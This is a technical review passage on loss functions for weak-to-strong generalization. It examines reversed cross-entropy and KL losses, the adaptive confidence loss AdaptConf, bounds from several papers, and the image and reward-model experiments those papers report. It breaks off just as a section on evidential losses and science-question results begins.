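In the running example, z is 2.20, z_w is −0.85 and p(1 − p) is 0.09. The gradients are 0.08 for reverse cross-entropy and 0.27 for reverse KL, compared with 0.60 for plain cross-entropy. The table adds other cases and uses α = 0.5 for the entropy version.

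| Student's probability for A | Weak label for A | Plain cross-entropy | Entropy version | Reverse cross-entropy | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 0.55 | 0.70 | −0.15 | −0.10 | −0.21 | −0.16 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.12 |

Both reversed losses contain the factor p(1 − p), which is largest when the student's probability p is 0.5 and approaches zero as p nears 0 or 1. They therefore behave much like plain cross-entropy at p = 0.55, but at p = 0.99, where plain cross-entropy has its largest gradients, the weak label has almost no effect on them.

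Reverse cross-entropy also depends on the supervisor's confidence, because z_w is zero when the weak label is 0.5. When the supervisor prefers B, the gradient equals p × (1 − p)|z_w|. The first factor, p, is the gradient of plain cross-entropy with a hard label B. The second, (1 − p)|z_w|, acts as a weight equal to the student's probability for the supervisor's answer times the supervisor's confidence in log-odds. AdaptConf as printed also uses the student's probability for the supervisor's answer, but in the opposite direction, giving the weak label a larger share of the target when that probability is lower.

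Neither reversed loss mixes the student's own answer into the target. On a single example, reverse KL is minimized when the student matches the weak label, as plain cross-entropy is. Reverse cross-entropy is minimized only when the student puts all its probability on the supervisor's preferred class. In this respect, both losses resemble a reliability weight more than a mixing weight.

The reversed losses considerably slow the fall in the student's confidence in its initial answer. With small steps of equal scale, a student that starts at 0.9 takes 1.25 times as long to fall to 0.5 under reverse KL as under plain cross-entropy, and 2.8 times as long under reverse cross-entropy. From 0.99, the factors are 3 and 14. Since fine-tuning often lasts only one or two epochs, a long enough delay can preserve an answer as well as a changed target would.

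The weighting helps only if the supervisor tends to be less confident when it is wrong. With a hard weak label, z_w is infinite, so the code has to set a minimum probability. If that minimum is 0.001, a wrong hard label in the running example produces a gradient of 0.62 under reverse cross-entropy, about eight times the gradient from a soft label of 0.3.

### Uncertain supervisors

Reverse cross-entropy has a gradient proportional to z_w, so when only some labels are uncertain, it gives them less influence than the others. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* describes the loss as less sensitive to the supervisor's uncertainty than plain cross-entropy, but that description applies when all labels move towards one half by the same factor. The paper proves that this change does not affect which student minimises the loss in a two-class task, in a proof that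 starts from nearly certain labels. Every z_w shrinks but none changes sign, so the best student still chooses the same classes.

The paper's switching loss, confidence-adaptive cross-entropy (CACE), builds on this idea. It measures the supervisor's confidence by how far the weak label is from 0.5, then applies reverse cross-entropy to the least confident 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of examples and plain cross-entropy to the rest. The rationale is that plain cross-entropy provides too little training signal on uncertain labels.

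That is true for an undecided student. With a weak label of 0.45 and a student at 0.5, both losses start with a gradient of 0.05. Plain cross-entropy stops moving the student at 0.45, while reverse cross-entropy keeps moving it towards B. The extra movement is useful if the supervisor's slight preferences are right more often than not.

The effect is the reverse for a confident student. On a weak label of 0.45, the gradient of reverse cross-entropy never exceeds about 0.05, while the gradient of plain cross-entropy can approach 0.55. CACE therefore nearly filters out the uncertain labels on examples where the student is already confident. Training another student without those labels would show how much of any gain comes from suppressing them.

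A reversed loss can also replace the weak-label term of the original confidence loss. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, using reverse cross-entropy, a hardened self-target and a shared α of 0.2. At that α, when training on one example with a threshold of 0.5, reversing the cross-entropy barely changes which weak labels can overturn a student's answer A. The weak label must give A a probability below 0.375 with ordinary cross-entropy and below about 0.38 with the reversed form, so the two differ mainly in speed. At α = 0.5, no soft weak label can overturn the answer under the original loss, but under the reversed version a label that gives A a probability below about 0.12 can.

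### A guarantee for reverse KL

These gradients describe one example at a time. Yao and colleagues also proved a result about the whole trained student. Let F* be the true class probabilities, F_w the supervisor's predictions and F_sw the student's, and let KL(g, h) be the average over inputs of Σ g log(g/h). If the student minimises reverse KL to the weak labels, then

KL(F*, F_sw) ≤ KL(F*, F_w) − KL(F_sw, F_w)

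The student is closer to the truth than its supervisor by at least the amount by which the two disagree. Training minimises this disagreement as far as the student can reach.

The theorem's two main assumptions are that the set of functions the student can learn contains the true function and that this set is convex, meaning that it also contains any weighted average of two of its functions. Yao and colleagues have in mind a student whose internal representation stays frozen while training adjusts only the last layer. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best function in the set for the full distribution of inputs. A second version allows for a finite sample and a set whose functions only come close to the true one. This version adds error terms and still requires convexity.

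A small example illustrates the inequality. Suppose the student cannot tell two questions apart, so it must give both the same probability for A. The true probability is 0.8 for both, and the supervisor's weak labels are 0.9 and 0.3. Minimizing reverse KL gives a student probability of 0.66, whose log-odds are the average of the two labels' log-odds. The supervisor's divergence from the truth is 0.289, and its disagreement with the student is 0.243. The student's divergence from the truth is 0.046, exactly the difference between those two values.

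Plain cross-entropy would select the average probability, 0.6. Its divergence from the truth is 0.092, which is still much lower than the supervisor's but above the 0.038 that the same inequality would allow, so the guarantee does not carry over to plain cross-entropy. The guarantee also doesn't establish that reverse KL is the better loss, because the theorem compares a student with its supervisor, not two students trained with different losses. If the true probability were 0.6, for example, plain cross-entropy would find it exactly and reverse KL would miss it slightly.

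The proof resembles dropping a perpendicular onto a flat surface. Training finds the point in the student's set that is closest to the supervisor. Because the set is convex, a small step t from that point towards the truth stays inside it and so cannot end closer to the supervisor. For small t, the change in distance is a term proportional to t plus another proportional to t², so the first term cannot be negative. Under reverse KL, that term is linear in the step, so its sign is the same for the full step to the truth. Adding up the distances then gives the inequality. Under ordinary KL, the corresponding term contains the logarithm of the changing prediction, and its sign after a small step does not determine its sign after the full one. Yao and colleagues conclude that ordinary KL may need a further assumption.

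### Where the guarantee fails

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, independently proved a parallel inequality for Bregman divergences, a broad family of losses that includes squared error and KL. They point out that the convexity assumption usually fails, even when training adjusts only the last layer. A linear layer followed by a sigmoid, which turns a logit into a probability, produces S-shaped curves. Averaging two such curves with steps in different places gives a curve with two steps, which no single S-shaped curve can match.

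Their remedy is to train a weighted average of k last layers. The inequality then holds up to an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, or to √(c/k) with c classes, provided the true function is in the original function class and regularisation keeps predictions away from 0 and 1. Their experiments mostly used k = 100. On real language and image data, the disagreement was still consistently larger than the student's gain, contrary to the inequality. They attribute much of this to the assumption that the true function is in the original function class, because even strong models trained on correct labels had a substantial test loss. When they measured the gain against the best strong model's predictions instead of the true labels, it matched the disagreement more closely.

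Full fine-tuning departs further from the theorem's conditions. It changes the representation along with the last layer, and the resulting set of functions need not be convex. The optimiser may also stop far from the best function in that set. A more flexible network doesn't solve the problem, because a student that can represent its supervisor exactly will minimise reverse KL by copying it, which reduces both the disagreement and the guaranteed gain to zero. A fully fine-tuned student may still beat its supervisor because it learns the task before it learns the supervisor's errors, but the theorem applies only to the end point of training. It also bounds the loss, and a lower loss does not guarantee higher accuracy.

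For reverse cross-entropy, Yao and colleagues have a much weaker result:

CE(F*, F_sw) ≤ ½ [CE(F*, F_w) − KL(F_sw, F_w)] + log k

Here CE is the average cross-entropy against the true labels and k is the number of classes. For two classes, log k is 0.69, the loss of a model that always predicts a probability of one half, so it is not negligible as they claim. If the supervisor's loss is 0.4 and the disagreement is 0.1, the bound is 0.84, which is worse than guessing. The bound therefore doesn't explain the good accuracy they found for reverse cross-entropy in most of their tests.

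### A bound without convexity

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* drops the convexity assumption and the requirement that the student can represent the truth. It averages over the randomness of training both models and obtains the same inequality with an added error term. For KL, that term is the product of two root-mean-square distances. The first is between the student's predictions and the truth. The second is between the student's log-probabilities and the average log-probabilities of all the supervisors that could have led to that student.

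The bound guarantees a gain only when this error term is smaller than the disagreement. The paper proves that the term vanishes in one case: linear regression with squared loss, where the student has far more random features than inputs and there are fewer training examples than input dimensions. As the student grows, it approaches the average supervisor rather than any particular one. For cross-entropy, the paper only conjectures a similar result.

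The paper also rewrites its bound to include the student's entropy as a term that raises the permitted loss. It concludes that more confident predictions help the student beat its supervisor, and cites the original confidence loss as a method that encourages them. But changing the entropy also changes other terms in the bound, and greater confidence helps only when it is in the right answer. Suppose the weak label for A is 0.3, the true answer is A, and the student moves from 0.3 to 0.1. Its entropy falls from 0.61 to 0.33, and without the error term the bound improves by 0.12. The student's actual loss rises from 1.20 to 2.30, so the error term must have grown to make up the difference.

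None of these three papers proves that a per-example mixing weight helps. The bound without convexity applies to a student trained with AdaptConf only because it applies to any student, however trained. The weight's effect is contained in an error term that nobody has calculated for such a loss. CACE and the reversed confidence loss from Yao and colleagues have experimental support but no theorem of their own.

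The proof for reverse KL extends to some simpler weights. If a reliability weight r(x) is fixed before training, weighting the loss is equivalent to changing how often each input occurs, and the guarantee holds on average over the reweighted inputs. The proof also extends to a fixed β(x) if the second target is fixed, such as the predictions of an earlier student. With reverse KL to both targets, the student in effect trains on a single blended label, and the guarantee is relative to that blend instead of the supervisor. The proof does not apply when the self-target or its weight changes with the student, as in the original confidence loss and AdaptConf, because the student is no longer finding the closest point to a fixed set of labels.

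## Image-classification experiments on the adaptive loss

No theorem shows that AdaptConf should beat the original confidence loss, so the evidence for it is experimental. Guo and colleagues ran the first experiments in early 2024, mostly with network designs from the 2010s. They adapted their set-up from knowledge distillation, in which a small network normally learns from the output probabilities of a larger one. In their experiments, the weaker network supervised the stronger one.

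Most of the comparison methods came from the same field. Ordinary distillation trains the student to match the supervisor's probabilities, so without correct labels it corresponds to plain cross-entropy on soft weak labels. Others match the two networks' internal features or the relations between examples. The original confidence loss was also a baseline, and AdaptConf had higher top-1 accuracy (the share of images for which the model's first choice is right) in all 34 comparisons with it.

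### Runs with and without correct labels

Only seven of the 34 comparisons clearly test weak-to-strong learning, because the student trained on the supervisor's output alone. In another seven, the student explicitly had the dataset's own labels as well, and it appears to have had them in the remaining 20.

The largest group of experiments with dataset labels used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. AdaptConf beat the original loss by 0.14 to 0.31 points in six pairs of networks from the same family, such as ResNet20 supervising ResNet56, and by 0.15 to 0.63 points in five pairs from different families. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the margins were 0.36 points with ResNet18 supervising ResNet34 and 0.30 points with MobileNet-V1 supervising ResNet50.

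Guo and colleagues report that their method surpassed strong models fine-tuned on whole datasets, but this holds only for students that had those datasets' labels as well as the supervisor's output. In all seven runs on supervisor output alone, the student finished below its strong ceiling. The table shows PGR for those runs, and its last column gives AdaptConf's lead, in accuracy points, over the original loss.

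| Supervisor and student | Supervisor accuracy | Strong ceiling | PGR, ordinary distillation | PGR, original loss | PGR, AdaptConf | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNet-V1, ResNet32x4 (CIFAR-100) | 72.40 | 79.90 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| ShuffleNet-V1, WRN-40-2 (CIFAR-100) | 72.40 | 77.20 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| MobileNet-V2, VGG13 (CIFAR-100) | 66.85 | 75.26 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
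| MobileNet-V2, ResNet50 (CIFAR-100) | 66.85 | 80.43 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| ShuffleNet-V2, ResNet32x4 (CIFAR-100) | 74.44 | 79.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.23 |
| ResNet50, ViT-B (ImageNet) | 80.36 | 83.53 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| ResNet101, ViT-B (iNaturalist) | 67.42 | 75.28 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.26 |

With MobileNet-V2 and ResNet50, which have the widest gap in the table, most of the improvement came from having a confidence term. The original loss added 1.16 points to ordinary distillation, and AdaptConf added another 0.19. With ShuffleNet-V1 and WRN-40-2, which have the narrowest gap on CIFAR-100, the original loss was slightly worse than ordinary distillation. This fits Burns and colleagues' earlier finding that the original loss helps most when the student is far stronger than the supervisor, but AdaptConf's lead over the original loss doesn't follow that pattern.

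The last two rows are closest to the original weak-to-strong design. ViT-B had been pretrained on ImageNet pictures without labels, so it had already learned something about images before training on weak labels. The CIFAR-100 students were stronger in that they had a better architecture, but they apparently started from random weights, so the self-target could not draw on any earlier learning.

Guo and colleagues also don't mention splitting the training images between supervisor and student, and conventional distillation uses the same images for both. If they did the same, the supervisor labeled images whose correct labels it had already been trained on. Its labels would then be more accurate than its score on new images, and every PGR in the table would be too high, though the ranking of the methods could still be right.

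### Few-shot learning and simulated label noise

In few-shot learning, a network must sort images into classes it has not trained on, with only a few labelled examples of each. Guo and colleagues used miniImageNet, with five classes and one or five examples per class. The student was a ResNet36, and the supervisors were a ResNet12 and a ResNet18. After ordinary classification training, AdaptConf scored 0.12 to 0.63 points higher than the original loss.

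The reported gains over the unaided student in these tests appear to be wrong. Guo and colleagues list improvements of 2.59 to 3.38 points, but the accuracies in the same table imply 0.51 to 1.38. The listed improvements would fit if the unaided student had scored 58.91% with one example and 76.85% with five, but the table gives 60.91% and 79.01%. Those lower scores would make the unaided student worse than either of its supervisors. The adaptive loss's lead over the original loss is unaffected, because it depends only on the accuracies of the students trained with those two losses.

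The second stage, meta-learning, trains the network on many small tasks. In this stage, AdaptConf scored 0.15 to 0.23 points higher than the original loss. With a ResNet12 supervisor that had also been meta-trained, AdaptConf tied with ordinary distillation at 66.08%, and with a meta-trained ResNet18 supervisor it scored 0.02 points higher than distillation. These two comparisons do not test weak-to-strong learning, because both supervisors were more accurate than the student trained without a supervisor. The student trained with the ResNet18 supervisor reached 65.95%, below the supervisor's 66.51%.

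For the label-noise tests, the researchers corrupted part of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, replacing 20% of labels at random or switching 40% to similar classes. The student was again a deeper version of the supervisor. AdaptConf had its largest leads over the original loss in these tests, at 1.09 and 1.03 points on CIFAR-10. It led there because the original loss made the student worse than both the supervisor and a student trained without one. AdaptConf exactly matched the unaided student, at 93.69% and 96.13%. On CIFAR-100, it beat the unaided student by 0.81 points with switched labels and 0.44 with random ones. With switched labels, it beat ordinary distillation by only 0.12 points.

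### How fair the comparison was

The CIFAR-100 accuracies are averages of three runs, reported without any measure of spread. If accuracy varied by 0.2 points from run to run, the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of 0.16 points, so a lead of 0.19 in a single pair would be weak evidence. The five leads on supervisor output alone are more convincing together. They average 0.27 points with a standard deviation of 0.09, which would be significant at the 1% level in a paired t-test. Random variation is unlikely to explain the advantage, but a systematic difference in how the researchers set up the two losses could.

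One such difference may be the warm-up. Guo and colleagues write the original loss with a constant α and the student's top class as the self-target, and mention neither the warm-up nor the median threshold of the 2023 recipe. The median threshold doesn't carry over directly to 100 classes, but the warm-up does. It should matter more for a student with random weights, whose first guesses have about a 1% chance of being right. At α = 0.5, these guesses would initially make up half the target.

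AdaptConf starts from nearly the same position, with β at about 0.5 when the student's probabilities are all about equal. β then falls on any image where the student becomes confident in a class the supervisor did not choose, so the printed formula provides some of the protection that the original loss gets from its warm-up. Restoring the baseline's warm-up might close a quarter-point gap.

The sweep of settings also favours AdaptConf. Guo and colleagues found that AdaptConf had a higher average accuracy across its range of T than the original loss had across its range of α. But they took α up to 0.9, and Burns and colleagues never set it above 0.75, so the average for the original loss includes settings its developers would have avoided. No value of T can raise AdaptConf's β above 0.5. The relevant comparison is between the best α and the best T, chosen on images not used for the final score.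 Guo and colleagues report accuracy on the validation images, do not describe a separate set for choosing α and T, and do not say which values produced the figures in their main tables.

If the code matches the printed formula, the limit on β also means that any small, consistent gain over the original loss at α = 0.5 would come from trusting the student less where the two models disagree, which is contrary to the method's rationale.

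Much of the gain could also come from a lower average weight. If the models agree on 75% of images and β averages 0.2 on the rest, the average weight is 0.425, and the original loss with α = 0.425 might do just as well. A stricter control would use 0.5 where the models agree and a single lower value where they disagree. Guo and colleagues ran neither control, but if the second matched AdaptConf, measuring the student's confidence on each image would have added nothing.

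### Reruns with pretrained students

Two later teams used both losses as baselines for their own methods, so neither team had a stake in which loss performed better. In both studies, pretrained students learned from weak labels on images that the supervisor had not trained on.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* includes an ImageNet test without any shift, using the same models as the vision experiment of Burns and colleagues. AlexNet, with an accuracy of 54.90%, supervised a DINO ViT-B/8 with a ceiling of 74.49%. The team searched a grid of settings for every method and averaged ten runs. Plain training on the weak labels gave 66.83%, AdaptConf 67.88% and the original loss 68.26%, or PGRs of 0.61, 0.66 and 0.68. The original loss therefore beat AdaptConf by 0.38 points, which is more than nine times the standard error of the difference (the standard deviations were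 0.12 and 0.04 points, respectively). When Guo and colleagues trained on supervisor output alone, AdaptConf beat the original loss by more than 0.38 points only with VGG13, where it led by 0.42.

The second rerun had more varied results. Li, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification*, used CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with text, as the student. Their main dataset, DomainNet, has 345 kinds of object in six visual styles. They trained CLIP either with a linear probe, which fits a new classifier to CLIP's fixed image features, or with prompt tuning, which adjusts the text input that CLIP compares with each image. They averaged results over five random seeds but did not report the spread.

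The table gives average accuracies in percent. BLIP is another image-and-text model, Clipart is one of the DomainNet styles, and OfficeHome is a smaller dataset with four styles. The averages are recalculated from the paper's individual accuracies because several of its printed averages are off by up to half a percentage point.

| Student and test | Ordinary distillation | Original loss | AdaptConf |
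|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, linear probe, DomainNet | 61.07 | 54.01 | 60.69 |
| CLIP, prompt tuning, DomainNet | 60.82 | 57.47 | 60.85 |
| BLIP, linear probe, DomainNet | 59.03 | 53.04 | 58.93 |
| BLIP, prompt tuning, DomainNet | 58.97 | 55.63 | 58.56 |
| CLIP, linear probe, Clipart, five supervisors | 68.00 | 66.61 | 68.61 |
| CLIP, prompt tuning, Clipart, five supervisors | 66.66 | 67.30 | 66.87 |
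| CLIP, linear probe, OfficeHome | 69.51 | 70.70 | 71.95 |
| CLIP, prompt tuning, OfficeHome | 71.45 | 72.92 | 73.70 |

AdaptConf beat the original loss by almost seven points in the first row, but was slightly worse than ordinary distillation. Most of its lead over the original loss came from two image styles. On infographics, the linear probe scored 18.37% with the original loss and 33.78% with AdaptConf, while the supervisor scored 31.71%. On Quickdraw, a set of rough sketches from an online game, the probe scored 30.59% with the original loss and 47.80% with AdaptConf, while the supervisor scored 46.70%. On ordinary photographs, where the supervisor was right 85.10% of the time, the original loss was slightly ahead of both AdaptConf and distillation.

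The supervisor's uncertainty is a plausible explanation. If the supervisor gives its top class probability q and the student's preferred class almost none, the original loss assigns about α of the target to the student's class and (1 − α)q to the supervisor's. The student's class therefore gets the larger share whenever α is above q/(1 + q). This threshold is 0.47 for a confident supervisor with q = 0.9, but only 0.23 for an unsure one with q = 0.3, which is quite possible with 345 classes. A moderate α can therefore lock in the student's early guesses on the examples where the supervisor is least sure, and a linear probe's guesses are poor early in training.

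AdaptConf resists this more, though not completely. With q = 0.3 and training on that image alone, the student's probability for the supervisor's class would settle at 55% of its probability for its own class under AdaptConf, compared with 30% under the original loss with α = 0.5. The smaller gap under AdaptConf makes it easier for training on the other images to change the student's answer. Li and colleagues don't report their α or mention a warm-up, so their baseline may have lacked the original protection against this failure. The ImageNet rerun, which used the original developers' code and tuned its settings, had no such collapse with 1,000 classes and a supervisor that was wrong almost half the time.

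Where the original loss did not collapse, the results were mixed. On Clipart, with each of five supervisors, AdaptConf scored 0.32 to 4.43 points higher than the original loss using a linear probe, but 0.05 to 0.73 points lower using prompt tuning. AdaptConf also led by 0.8 to 1.3 points on OfficeHome and by 1.4 to 2.1 points in a separate Clipart test of two CLIP versions. In both of those tests it beat ordinary distillation by 2.2 to 4.2 points, whereas the two methods nearly tied on DomainNet.

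In the main DomainNet tests, neither confidence loss improved much on ordinary distillation, but changing which parameters were trained did. Li and colleagues' method uses ordinary distillation to learn one vector for each class, starting from CLIP's encoding of a phrase such as "a photo of a" followed by the class name. It reached 64.74%, about four points above both ordinary distillation and AdaptConf, whether those used a linear probe or prompt tuning.

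## Text experiments by the authors of reversed and evidential losses

Burns and colleagues designed the original confidence loss for language models. The original experiments on reversed and evidential losses also used text, so they are closer to the confidence loss's intended use than the image tests are.

### Reversed losses on preference data

Yao and colleagues compared forward and reversed losses on reward models, which score a chatbot's responses. Each example is a user's message with two responses, and the model should give a higher score to the one that people preferred. They used two datasets, CAI-Harmless, which is about avoiding harm, and part of HH-RLHF, which is about being helpful. They divided each dataset into 4,000 examples with correct labels, 4,000 to be given weak labels and 4,000 for testing. The four sizes of GPT-2 form six supervisor-student pairs, which makes 12 settings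 across the two datasets.

In results averaged over three seeds, reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence beat forward KL in all 12 settings, and reverse cross-entropy matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10. Yao and colleagues report similar trends for Pythia, another family of small language models.

The two counts are less independent than they look, because forward KL and ordinary cross-entropy train the student identically and so are the same baseline. If neither loss were better and the settings were independent, the probability of 12 wins out of 12 would be 1 in 4,096. But the settings share four pretrained models and two test sets, so the result is good evidence for these models and datasets and much weaker evidence about others.

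The guarantee for reverse KL probably doesn't explain the advantage. Students trained with reversed losses matched or beat their supervisors in 10 of the 12 settings but did worse in the other two, which the theorem rules out when its assumptions hold. In experiments on synthetic data, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) found that the student's gain was about equal to its disagreement with the supervisor under reverse KL, as the theory suggests. Forward KL showed nearly the same pattern, even though it lacks the guarantee.

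A simpler explanation is that reversed losses give confident weak labels more influence than ordinary cross-entropy does. When the student is still undecided, a weak label of 0.99 produces a gradient about five times as large as a label of 0.6 does under cross-entropy, and about eleven times as large under either reversed loss. This bias is useful when the supervisor is well calibrated, and it would matter most in short training runs like these, which made one pass through 4,000 examples in batches of 16, or 250 updates.

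All the losses also used the same learning rate, 0.00001. This may not be fair, because the reversed losses have larger gradients while the student is undecided and smaller ones once it is confident. Tuning the learning rate separately for each loss would show how much of the advantage comes from faster early learning.

### The direct test against the original loss

Yao and colleagues ran a further test on CAI-Harmless to see whether a reversed loss beats the original confidence loss, since beating plain cross-entropy doesn't show this. Both students had a hardened self-target with a mixing weight of 0.2 and differed only in whether the weak-label term used ordinary or reverse cross-entropy.

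The reversed version had the higher average accuracy in all six GPT-2 pairs, again over three seeds. The paper plots the results as bars with standard deviations but doesn't give the margins as numbers. If the losses were equally good and the pairs independent, the reversed version would win all six comparisons with a probability of 1 in 64. But GPT-2-Base was the supervisor in three pairs and GPT-2-XL was the student in three, so a peculiarity of either model could affect half of the comparisons.

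The confidence term improved results only modestly. This is unsurprising because its mixing weight was 0.2, well below the original caps of 0.5 and 0.75. The original loss also helps less when the two models are close in size. GPT-2-XL has only about 12 times as many parameters as GPT-2-Base, and the other pairs are closer still. The test therefore compares the reversed loss with a mild version of the original, under conditions where even the full version might not have helped much.

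At this weight, reversing the cross-entropy hardly changes which weak labels can overturn the student's answer, so the advantage must come mainly from how quickly the student learns from each label and how much influence that label has. The same mechanism could explain the results without a confidence term, so the test doesn't show that reversed losses and self-targets work especially well together.

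The original recipe's batch-median threshold also doesn't suit the preference data. Yao and colleagues always list the preferred response first, so the correct label is always 1, and a median threshold would wrongly harden half of the predictions to 0. (The model can't exploit the ordering, because its output depends on the difference between two separate scores.) A fixed threshold of 0.5 makes more sense, but then neither student has the balancing that Burns and colleagues found important on some datasets.

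A follow-up, *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), compared six f-divergences as measures of distance between student and supervisor. An f-divergence averages a convex function of the ratio between two probabilities. The family includes forward and reverse KL, their sum (the Jeffreys divergence), and the squared Hellinger distance, which adds up (√p − √q)² over the classes. The runs with a confidence term used a mixing weight of 0.5, closer to the original than in the earlier work, and a warm-up over the first half of training instead of the original first fifth.

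On both preference datasets, students trained with reverse KL or the Jeffreys divergence were slightly more accurate than those trained with ordinary cross-entropy in most settings. This agrees with the earlier test but is weaker, because the earlier advantage held in all settings. At a mixing weight of 0.5, a confident weak label can still overturn the student's answer under reverse KL, whereas no soft weak label can do so under the original loss when the threshold is 0.5. The small advantage could come from this difference or from a change in the speed of learning.

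Yao, Xu and colleagues also prove that any two of these divergences become equivalent when each has a confidence term and one of those terms is suitably transformed. The transformation can differ from one example to the next, and in practice nobody applies it. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that two divergences with the same ordinary confidence term will perform equally well. The authors note that the best mixing weight may differ between divergences, so testing them all at one shared weight doesn't show how well each would perform at its own best weight.

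### Label noise

If reversed losses help because they favour confident labels, they should help less when confidence predicts accuracy poorly. Yao and colleagues list this as a limitation and warn that reverse KL may amplify extreme noise. The follow-up study tested the effect of noise by replacing a fraction of the weak labels with their complements, so that 0.99 becomes 0.01.

With 10% to 40% of the labels flipped, reverse KL still beat cross-entropy in many cases, which is compatible with the explanation above. If 30% of labels are flipped, a label that was 99% likely to be right is still right 70% of the time, while one that was 60% likely to be right falls to 54%, so confidence is still informative, but less so. Yao, Xu and colleagues found that the Hellinger distance did best at these noise levels, sometimes beating the next-best loss by as much as 3 points. Its advantage shrank when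 they added the confidence term to training without artificial noise.

The comparison is not meaningful when 50% of the labels are flipped at random. Reversing every label would then produce an equally likely dataset, so the labels contain no information about which answer is right. The table gives the average accuracy over the six model pairs, in percent.

| Loss | CAI-Harmless | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
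| Cross-entropy | 33.2 | 51.8 |
| Reverse KL | 29.5 | 52.0 |
| Jeffreys divergence | 30.8 | 52.0 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 30.3 | 54.5 |
| Pearson χ² divergence | 35.4 | 52.8 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 35.4 | 53.0 |

Yao, Xu and colleagues conclude that the χ² and Jensen–Shannon divergences are more robust to extreme noise than cross-entropy and consistently beat it by at least 1 point. Each beat cross-entropy in 10 of the 12 settings, but by less than a point in several of them. More importantly, every student did worse than guessing on CAI-Harmless, so a higher score there may only mean that the student learned a misleading pattern more slowly.

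In 10 of the 12 settings, reverse KL's accuracy was further from 50% than cross-entropy's, on the same side. With GPT-2-Base supervising GPT-2-Medium on CAI-Harmless, for example, cross-entropy scored 40.4% and reverse KL 30.2%. We would expect this from a loss that learns faster from confident labels, whether they are right or wrong. The evidence is limited because these appear to be single runs. Every accuracy in the detailed results matches, after rounding, a whole number of correct answers out of 4,000, which would rarely happen if the accuracies were averages over several runs.

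### How Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong works

Reversed losses take their information about uncertainty from the weak label's probabilities. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, by Cui, Zhang and colleagues, also uses labels from several weak supervisors for each example and the student's prediction of how uncertain its own probabilities are. The method builds on evidential deep learning, which Sensoy and colleagues introduced in 2018.

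An ordinary classifier turns its outputs into one set of class probabilities. An evidential classifier instead outputs a positive number α_k for each class k (unrelated to the mixing weight α). These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. Its average probability for class k is α_k/α_0, where α_0 is the sum of all the α_k.

The total α_0 measures how firm the prediction is. With two classes, the values (9, 1) and (90, 10) both give class A an average probability of 0.9, but (90, 10) allows much less variation around it. The values (1, 1) make every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, which represents no evidence. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) explains that an ordinary student can represent only the average and discards the information about how firm the prediction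 is.

The training loss has two parts. For a weak label that names class k, the first part is the negative log-likelihood, which measures how improbable the label is under the student's Dirichlet distribution:

NLL = log α_0 − log α_k

The second part is a regulariser, a penalty on evidence for the wrong classes. It sets the labelled class's parameter to 1, leaves the others as they are, and measures the KL divergence between the resulting Dirichlet distribution and the one with no evidence. With two classes and a label of A, this comes to

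R = log α_B − 1 + 1/α_B

This penalty is zero when α_B is 1 and grows with the evidence for B, to 0.19 at α_B = 2 and 1.40 at α_B = 10. Its coefficient rises during training so that the student can explore before the penalty takes full effect. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes the resulting caution away from the training data as an intentional feature of evidential learning.

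For a soft weak label, the method computes this loss once for each class and weights the results by the supervisor's probabilities. It then takes a weighted sum over the supervisors. Like the original confidence loss, it adds a hardened self-target with a warm-up, but it scores that target with the evidential loss also.

### What the evidential loss changes

Although it is described in Bayesian terms, the negative log-likelihood, log α_0 − log α_k, is the ordinary cross-entropy of the student's average probability for class k, α_k/α_0. The α values (9, 1) and (90, 10) therefore have the same loss, so this term does not train the student to produce a meaningful total, α_0.

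Cui and colleagues use several supervisors to estimate the distribution of opinion behind their labels. But the formula adds up a separate loss for each supervisor, and each loss is linear in that supervisor's probabilities, so the total depends only on the weighted average of the weak labels. With equal weights, three supervisors that assign probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.20 to A train the student exactly as three that all assign 0.70 would.

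A joint likelihood for all the labels would distinguish the two cases. If the student's distribution is (1, 1), two supervisors who draw their hard labels from the same unknown probability agree two-thirds of the time. If it is (100, 100), they agree only about half the time. How often they agree is therefore evidence about the total, but the printed loss doesn't use it.

The simple alternative in the experiments averages the cross-entropies over the supervisors, which is also equivalent to training on their average label. The two methods therefore differ only in the regulariser and in how the software converts the network's outputs into α_k.

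Suppose the combined target for class A on one example, including the self-target, is t. If the coefficient on the regulariser is 1 and no α_k can fall below 1, training on that example alone gives an average prediction somewhat closer to 0.5 than t is. Targets of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.65 give predictions of 0.91, 0.69 and 0.57, respectively. The prediction stays on the same side of 0.5, but the student loses most of its confidence where the sources of the target disagree.

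This could counteract a weakness of the original loss, which in the running example keeps the student's prediction for A at 0.65 even if A is wrong. The regulariser would leave the prediction at 0.57, where other examples could more easily change the student's answer. If the evidential loss works this way, it should help mainly when there is a self-target.

### Results on science questions

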